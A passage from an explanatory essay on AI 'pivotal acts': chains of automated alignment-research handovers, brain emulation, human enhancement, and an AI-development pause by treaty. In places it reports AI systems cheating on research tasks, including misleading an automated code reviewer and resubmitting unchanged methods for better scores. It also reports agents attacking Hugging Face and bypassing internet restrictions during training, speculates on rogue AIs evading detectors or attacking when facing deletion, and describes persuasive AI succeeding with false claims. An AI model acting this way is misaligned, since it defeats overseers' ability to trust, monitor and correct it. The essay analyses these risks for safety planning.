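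Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its code. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating, but another Claude model did the monitoring and may have missed some cases.

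One part of the study came close to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it optimised for the same audit that produced the 65% score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

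Opus 4.8, which did so well at raising scores, did much worse when independent researchers gave it less clearly defined problems and experts judged its research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, which the researchers behind the original papers reviewed. They rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question.

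AI companies have also measured how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figures show how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

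In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which cover AI research in general. Neither company's figures show that alignment research is keeping up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as the intern announcement.

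Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment could fall behind capabilities because feedback on it may be slower. Their automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took about half an hour. But some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one reliably. AI companies usually get quicker feedback when they try to make a model more capable.

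### A chain of handovers

Under Leike's plan, alignment must hold through many handovers. Bowkis and colleagues describe a series in which humans and Agent 0 produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps produce the evidence for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. Each agent must be aligned, and people must also be able to assess its research on the next one.

If each handover preserves alignment with probability p, independently of the others, then n handovers in a row succeed with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.95, the chance that all succeed is about 60% over ten handovers and falls below half at the fourteenth. For a 90% chance over ten handovers, each would have to succeed about 98.95% of the time, or fail about once in 95.

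Nobody knows what p is. The Sonnet 5 experiment produced an audit score, which can't be converted into a probability that the successor is aligned. The handovers are also unlikely to be independent, since developers would probably use related methods each time. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the handovers have in common and whether they get easier or harder.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all succeed |
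|---|---|
| Independent, with a 5% risk each | 60% |
| All rely on one assumption that is 95% likely to be true | 95% |
| Each has a 5% risk from a different flaw, and no two flaws occur together | 50% |
| Even odds that every handover has a 1% risk or that every handover has a 9% risk | 65% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
| The risk starts at 1% and grows by half each time | 27% |

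If every handover relies on the same method and the only doubt is whether that method works, developers face one gamble instead of ten, and the whole chain is more likely to succeed than the simple calculation suggests. Whether the risk rises or falls from one handover to the next can matter even more. Leike and Carlsmith hope that better AI researchers will make each handover safer than the last, while Bowkis and colleagues fear that successors will become harder to test as they become more capable.

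Correlated mistakes do harm when they affect the evidence for a single handover. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they provide far less support than ten independent results would. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share mistakes.

An invented example shows how much it can matter if safety tests share a blind spot. Suppose that 30% of successors come out of training misaligned, that aligned ones always pass three safety tests, and that each test misses 20% of the misaligned ones. If the tests err independently, only 0.8% of misaligned systems pass all three, and a successor that passes has about a 0.3% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. About 10% of misaligned systems then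 pass all three, and the chance that a successor that passes is misaligned rises to about 4%. Over ten handovers, developers who assumed that the tests were independent would put the chance that all ten successors are aligned at 97%, when it would actually be 65%.

Developers can also catch a failure and try again, which the simple calculation leaves out. If each attempt has a 5% risk of failure and tests catch 80% of failures, retrying raises the success rate of a handover to about 99%, and ten handovers in a row all succeed 90% of the time. This works only if a new attempt removes the fault. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one whose faults the tests can't detect. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously but doesn't think it is inevitable. He points out that training a model directly against a test is much more likely to hide faults than using the test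 only as a final check.

Smaller steps between generations might help, because each successor would be more like the system that developers already understand, but they would also require more handovers. If halving the step only halves the risk of failure at each handover, twenty handovers at 2.5% are no better than ten at 5%, and both chains succeed about 60% of the time. If halving the step cuts the risk to a quarter, twenty handovers succeed 78% of the time. But some risks, such as theft of the model or a careless error in training, may stay the same at each handover however small the step, and these make a longer chain more likely to fail.

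More handovers also take more time. Fitting twenty into three months, Yudkowsky's shortest window, would leave four and a half days for each. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours, more than half that time, just looking for good training data, and it was working on faults that people already knew how to measure.

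## Emulating or enhancing human researchers

The main weakness of automated alignment research is that people may have to take an AI's conclusions on trust. In another kind of pivotal act, people do the research and AI only supplies technology that makes them faster or smarter. The best-known version is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer.

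Arbital describes a limited AI that can build nanotechnology. Its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail, and they ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases. Its makers then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail. Arbital counts the act as pivotal because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

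An AI that emulates or enhances human researchers needs the same kind of engineering ability as one that melts GPUs, but it would build a device in one place instead of finding chips all over the world.

### Ten thousand years in one

Fifty people running at 10,000 times normal speed would do 500,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Each would live through 10,000 years in that time, about twice the length of recorded history. Even in three months, the shortest window Yudkowsky allowed, each would have 2,500 years.

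Half a million ordinary researchers could also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but only by working in parallel. If solving alignment took thirty steps, each needing a year of thought and depending on the one before, they would still need thirty years, while the uploads would need about 26 hours.

Running uploads faster only speeds up their thinking, though. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers waited about half an hour for each small training run, and an upload would experience that wait as nearly seven months. Unless their computers were also much faster, the uploads would have to rely mainly on theory, the part of alignment research that people find hardest to check.

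### Reading a brain and making it run

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation must produce the same behaviour as the original through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. As with other AIs, nobody could verify the aims of such an imitation.

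The AI's first task is to scan a brain in enough detail to show its synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Today, scientists chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes.

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a 2024 map of a female's brain, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest human sample at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully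 corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original project on *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the state-of-the-field report, estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that newer methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. At that rate of $1.43 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. AI already does much of the tracing, so mapping is the task on which present systems help most.

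The second task is to work out how the brain behaves from how it is built. A wiring map doesn't show how strong each signal is or how signals change with learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the general problem unsolved. Recordings from living brains would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in *C. elegans*.

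Crude models can still do surprisingly well. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 fly map into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rules and fitting a single number, the overall synapse strength. The model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model based on this work to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explained that only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons came from the fly map. Another model predicted the remaining properties,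 or the modellers set them to one value for the whole brain.

Shiu's model also leaves out learning. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, identifies the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. Observing those changes would require following the same synapses in an intact brain, but the imaging methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. The memo predicts that a copy with slightly wrong rules would resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with altered emotions, learning and personality.

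This is a particular problem for Arbital's plan. A copy that couldn't learn would be useless as a researcher, since it would forget its own results. If it learned slightly wrongly, the errors could accumulate for up to 10,000 years, so the long sequence of thought that makes the act valuable also requires the copy to be more accurate.

### Running fifty people fast

The memo estimates that one emulation at normal speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to provide enough memory for the synapses. At the central figure of 20,000, fifty emulations would need a million H100-equivalents. That is about 5% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so enough chips already exist to run all fifty.

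Running them faster is much harder. The simulation updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. The author thinks current connections between chips might allow about five times normal speed. At 100 times, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network. At 10,000 times, it would have only 10 nanoseconds, and light travels just three metres in that time. A better design could relax this limit, since signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds. But the AI would almost certainly have to invent a new kind of computer.

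These estimates are rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations. The largest simulations run so far are slower still. One, with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its connections came from brain-imaging data at a resolution of three millimetres, not from any person's actual wiring.

| Speed of the fifty uploads | Researcher-years per calendar year | Time in sequence per calendar year | Time in sequence in three months |
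|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times normal | 500,000 | 10,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 100 times normal | 5,000 | 100 years | 25 years |
| 5 times normal | 250 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 120 times slower than normal | 0.4 | 3 days | 18 hours |

At five times normal speed, the fifty emulated researchers would do the work of 250 ordinary ones. Renting the chips would cost about $2 million an hour, or $8,000 for each hour of research. Hiring 200 more people would be far cheaper. The act depends on speeds that today's hardware can't provide.

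### Checking the copy

The AI's last task is to make sure the emulation is accurate without running an emulated person. It could test its methods on mice, or on slices of living human brain tissue that surgeons have removed from patients. Neither test would show whether an emulated researcher had kept their judgement. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that different settings of a model can produce similar activity, so a match with brain recordings doesn't prove that the model works the way the brain does.

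The human operators would eventually have to run an uploaded person and talk to them. The person's friends might notice a gross fault within an hour, but not a slow change that takes decades to appear. At full speed, the operators could run one upload through fifty years in less than two days and inspect the result, but their test subject would then be a person who had lived those fifty years.

Keeping the AI from modelling minds may also be difficult. An AI that knows how neurons work and has fifty complete brain scans has most of what it needs to build a detailed model of a person. Arbital's example assumes that the AI won't build one, so ensuring that it doesn't is a large part of the act's alignment requirement.

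### How soon it could happen

Without much more capable AI, uploading is probably decades away. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the human one could take a further 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom earlier estimated about a 50% chance of it by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

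AGI could shorten this, but laboratory work would still take time. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn the rules that neurons follow, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. It adds 2 to 4 months for tests on mice and another 2 to 4 for the human scan. The total of 7 to 20 months might fit into Yudkowsky's two-year window but not his three-month one. Nanotechnology might speed this up, but the memo argues that even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan, since any method has to extract petabytes of information spread throughout the brain. With any method like today's, the fifty volunteers would have to die before anyone knew whether their copies worked.

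### Does the work stay in human hands?

Uploading is attractive mainly because people with ordinary human motives would do the alignment research. Some supporters also want the uploads to monitor AI projects worldwide and step in before one becomes dangerous, which would destroy much less than melting GPUs would.

But uploading technology might produce dangerous AI before it produced any uploads. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe include a detailed brain scan that reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, which quickly leads to brain-like AI with the wrong values. Someone who only wants a powerful AI could stop once they understood the brain's general principles, without accurately copying any particular person. People trying to upload researchers would still need to make copies that stayed accurate over years of subjective life.

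The memo argues that this danger is small because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But that estimate covers modest early research, while Arbital's warning is about a complete scan of a human brain. In Arbital's example, the first group would already have a very powerful AI, so the greatest risk would come from scans or neuron rules leaking to developers who didn't have one. Uploading would therefore require strict secrecy as well as good engineering.

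The uploads might also stop being the people others trusted. The author warns that a flawed copy could be effectively drunk or insane, and doubts that even a perfect one would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. A one-hour meeting with an outsider would last nearly fourteen months for an upload, so outsiders couldn't supervise the group normally. Fifty people who could think for centuries before anyone responded might gain great power over everyone else.

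Operators could limit these risks by running each upload for a few subjective years, then starting a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes. Human scientists already pass ideas between generations in much this way. But each time operators started a fresh copy, they would have to switch off someone who had lived through those years.

More time wouldn't necessarily bring agreement either, because experiments may not be able to settle some questions about alignment. If the fifty split 30 to 20 over whether a design was safe, people outside would have to choose between arguments they might not be able to follow. They would have much the same difficulty with an automated researcher's work. An important advantage of the uploads is that fifty independently chosen people are unlikely to share a hidden plan from the start, whereas fifty copies of one AI might.

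Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He is now less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is developing.

### Making living people smarter

Enhancing living people would not require copying a brain. Yudkowsky came to favour this approach as he lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. By 2023 he thought nobody would solve it within a few years, and that a sane world would shut down AI development and enhance human intelligence instead. An enhanced person would start with a mind much like everyone else's, and many people are already kind in the ways he would want a powerful mind to be. He still expected problems, because breeders who select for one trait often change others by accident, and people enhanced beyond the normal human range might develop in strange ways.

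Much of this work needs no advanced AI. Clinics can already use genetic scores to choose between embryos. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten would add only about 2.5 IQ points. That is half the gain that Arbital dismisses as too small to be pivotal.

Even a reliable gain of five IQ points for everyone would fall short of Arbital's standard, which requires enhanced people to be qualitatively smarter than any unenhanced person. If IQ follows a normal curve at the extremes, the number of people above 160 would roughly quadruple, which might help research a great deal, but the smartest people would be only about five points ahead of the smartest today.

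Larger gains would probably require editing many genes at once, or finding a treatment that works on adult brains. Specialised AI could help by predicting what genetic changes do and designing the tools to make them. It wouldn't need to model people's thoughts or run a long project alone, and doctors could test its proposals in ordinary trials. Yudkowsky's proposed halt to AI development would have exempted AI that worked only on biology and had not trained on internet text.

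Enhancement therefore requires much less capability and alignment from an AI than uploading does, but it takes much longer. A child born in 2027 would be 25 in 2052, and no AI can make childhood much shorter. Yudkowsky himself doubted that there was time for genetically engineered children to grow up. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no known treatment comes close to the gains Arbital describes. Enhancement can work as a pivotal act only if something else holds back dangerous AI while people develop the treatments and any enhanced children grow up.

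## Pausing AI development, by force or by agreement

Enhanced children would need about 25 years to grow up, during which nobody could be allowed to build a dangerous AI. A pause in AI development could provide that time. It would require persuading or forcing AI developers to stop, detecting anyone who starts again, acting against them, and keeping all this going until powerful AI is safe to build. AI could help with each of these four tasks, but how capable it must be depends mainly on who resists the pause.

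*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows in detail what a pause by agreement might involve. The treaty is an alternative to a pivotal act, drafted by researchers at MIRI, the institute that popularized that term. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large AI training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use existing AI. The table compares this with the plan to melt every GPU.

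| Task | One actor against everyone else | Governments that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | AI-designed machines search the planet | Each government registers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days |
| Stop dangerous use | The machines destroy the chips | Inspectors check what the chips are doing, or that they are off |
| Prevent replacement | The machines stay active for years | Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered site |
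| Settle doubtful cases | The AI decides | A government has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the treaty's council orders an inspection |

The governments in the right-hand column don't need advanced AI for any of this, because their inspectors can work with cameras, records and permission to enter the building. An actor without that permission needs an AI that can get past every owner, army and police force that objects. One commenter in this debate pointed out that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anyone's agreement, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed could stop AI research without any AI.

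Some countries will usually refuse a pause, and how hard it is to impose depends on which ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think the two countries together could bring in or suppress everyone else with ordinary tools such as trade restrictions. A pause that either of them opposed would be far harder to impose, and might well require the kind of AI the pause is meant to prevent.

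### One actor or many

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the plan in the middle column even if nobody carries it out. He has met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first laboratory with safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. Like Yudkowsky, they feared that another project would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Critch agrees about the danger but says that if the other projects continued, the world would be allowing it, not one laboratory. Well before a company has AGI, it will probably have AI that can do things influential outsiders thought impossible. The company can show these outsiders what its AI can do, and they can help bring in regulation.

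Critch also thinks that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm by itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that a laboratory planning to burn the world's GPUs would frighten its rivals, who might expect it to destroy the world by mistake and would hurry to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch expects the members of such a team to distrust each other more as the team grows, and to feel pressure to use their AI before rivals can interfere.

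Critch is predicting how people would behave, and he has no data on this. If he is right about the rivals, though, planning a pivotal act also makes it harder to perform. Frightened rivals would build faster, leaving less time for the act. They would also hide their hardware and make backups, so the AI would have to be more capable to stop them.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that a competent worldwide effort would be better, but none exists, so the task falls to whoever first develops AI capable of it. In a 2024 forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. He reasons that once many groups have self-improving AGI, whichever attacks first will probably win.

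Critch still wants to change humanity's course, a result he calls a pivotal outcome, but through a pivotal process rather than a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch concedes that the example needs many improvements before it would protect anyone. He claims only that the process would be safer and more practical than the act, not that humanity will manage it.

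In a reply under the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who objected. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

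Other readers asked whether an AI could hack the immune system. One who knew a lot about hardware argued that engineers can already build systems that nobody can realistically break into. Such systems keep their code in memory that can't be changed, accept very few inputs, and use several computers that vote on each result. Another reader doubted that anyone could build a rogue-AI detector this way, because it would have to interpret messy data from unsafe machines and its software would need ongoing updates. A clever AI would only need to prevent the detector from raising an alarm until the AI had moved out of the emitters' reach. The first reader also worried about false alarms, particularly if the suspicious computer was in China or Russia and the emitters were American.

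The draft treaty avoids some of these problems, because counting chips is easier than recognising a rogue AI by its behaviour. It also addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness, because it is a pivotal process whose numbered articles set out extensive monitoring and use of force.

### Detecting violations

Scher and colleagues' draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

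They would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. The thresholds are guesses, which they deliberately set low.

Inspectors would also need to find the chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed for low-precision arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters on the assumption that they are equally efficient, although real ones would lose some speed.

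| H100s in a hidden cluster | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Close to the size where it may become quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are hard to police because a cheat could hide one and use it to break the limit within months or even days. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is enough for 660 clusters of 1,000. The low limit gives some protection, since a run 100 times the limit would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

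Under the draft, governments would promise whistleblowers asylum and combine their reports with sales records, power readings and satellite images. They could also demand to inspect suspicious sites, but the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of itself. Each would have to rely on its own spies to watch the other, and both would receive all the information that the treaty's technical staff collect.

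AI could help with much of this. It could compare millions of sales and power records, or rerun part of a declared workload to check whether the owner described it truthfully. It could also help design chips that report their own use and resist tampering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such chips would take two to five years if the opponents were capable states that feared getting caught. AI agents that can already do all the engineering for a research paper might shorten that time. The agents would not need to be trustworthy, because human experts and rival governments could attack the designs to find flaws. But AI that is good at finding flaws in chips would also help anyone who wanted to cheat.

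Progress in AI has already made detection harder. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables. That was a good safeguard in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not obviously do much to help build superintelligence. Finished models now do a growing share of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own estimate, so inspectors would also have to know what those models are being used for. Scher and colleagues had warned that such controls, which are more invasive, would become necessary once AI could automate much of AI development.

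### Acting against violators

The draft's first penalties are trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a government may take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

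States already have the weapons to force a pause, so AI adds less here than it does to the other pivotal acts. Better hacking tools might let states disable a data centre without killing anyone, which would make a threat to do so more credible. But an AI that could reliably break into a well-defended military data centre would be one of the dangers the treaty is meant to control.

A violation by the United States or China would be the hardest to deal with. The parties promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre would decide for itself whether to treat it as one. Either country could also veto any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues mention a technical remedy that they left out of the draft, in which each country installs a switch that can permanently shut off the other's chips. The switches would have to be secure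 against everyone else, including any AI running on those chips. AI could help engineers build and test them.

The answer to Yudkowsky's question about violence is therefore that most governments would face economic pressure and a credible threat of limited strikes. The two strongest would mainly restrain each other, much as they would under the mutual threat of sabotage described earlier, but with inspectors, registers and a way to settle disputes.

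### Making the pause last

Algorithms improve even when the number of chips doesn't grow. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that governments could safely ignore would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

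The draft's thresholds allow an estimate of how long a pause could last. When the pause begins, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in a week, a hundredth of the banned amount. If algorithms become *a* times more efficient each year, a week on those chips will achieve as much as a training run at the original threshold after ln 100 / ln *a* years.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a week on 16 H100s matches the original ban |
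|---|---|
| 3 times (historical trend) | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1.1 times | 48 |

A pause could last 25 years with the same thresholds only if algorithmic progress stayed at or below about 20% a year. The draft therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods and AI chips, which Scher and colleagues dislike but consider necessary. A single discovery could still undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

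Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow what many of them do. Inspectors would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in suspicious organisations. These checks are less reassuring now that AIs also do AI research. A company's researchers might change fields and truthfully tell an inspector so, while copies of an AI continued their old project.

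A country could also leave the agreement. The draft requires it to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the machines for making chips. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that kept its AI chips could act much faster than North Korea did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the supply chain might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They still prefer monitoring, because it preserves the benefits of existing AI.

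They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and a consensus about which methods work. This might take decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Automated alignment research might shorten the wait, but they consider it irresponsible to count on that.

If a pause ended too early, the world would need a standing defence against any uncontrolled AI that appeared. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Attackers sometimes have a lasting advantage, as they may with biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI that can attack computer systems may arrive before anyone has secured them all.

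Some AIs might also attack when they expected to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another forum post, suggests that an AI facing deletion might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. Others might misjudge their chances, or want something less than world domination. Failed attacks could give people a useful warning, but threats would do little to deter an AI that expected deletion anyway.

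An invented example shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose that 100 developers have dangerous AI, that each AI has a 1% chance of attacking each year, and that a worldwide defence stops 95% of attacks. If all these chances are independent, the probability of ten years without a successful attack is about 61%. With ten developers, it would be 95%. To reach 95% with 100 developers, the defence would have to stop 99.5% of attacks. So a treaty that only kept the number of developers small would still make defence much easier.

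### Getting agreement

Obtaining governments' consent may be the most valuable thing AI could do, because it saves so much effort later. AI can already help draft technical annexes and test a proposed text for loopholes. It can also negotiate in simple settings. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. But Scher and colleagues already have a draft agreement, and they say governments are not worried enough about superintelligence to sign it.

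Evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a conversation about something else.

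| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also persuaded 48% of the people who were initially opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by under 7 pence.

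The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

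AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders no longer had any measurable effect. A pause that depended on public support for 25 years would need the persuasion to continue, and its opponents could use the same AI to argue for ending it. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes. Nobody knows whether AI would be as persuasive with a head of government who has advisers, enemies and very little time.

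Some people would object to this kind of persuasion even if it worked. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide what they argue for. A laboratory that used its AI to turn the public against its competitors would gain power over those competitors. Critch counts an AI-generated media campaign to get competitors legally shut down as sabotage, alongside hacking them and destroying their hardware.

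This objection matters because the case for a pause by agreement depends on real consent. If an AI wins people over with a flood of claims they can't check, a powerful AI would be making humanity's decision through manipulation, just as it would through force with the GPU-melting machines. People may also withdraw their support when they find out. Showing outsiders what an AI can do, as Critch suggests, is different because they can examine the evidence and reach another conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues also think AI could leave people better informed if its claims were accurate and people could absorb them. That would require little persuasive skill, but both the AI and the people who instruct it would have to be very honest.

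### How far agreement had come by late 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, mostly after frightening incidents. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company then paused all other training that involved tool use for its most capable models.

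These companies showed that they can stop when they are worried enough. But each decided for itself when to stop and restart, and competitors were free to continue.

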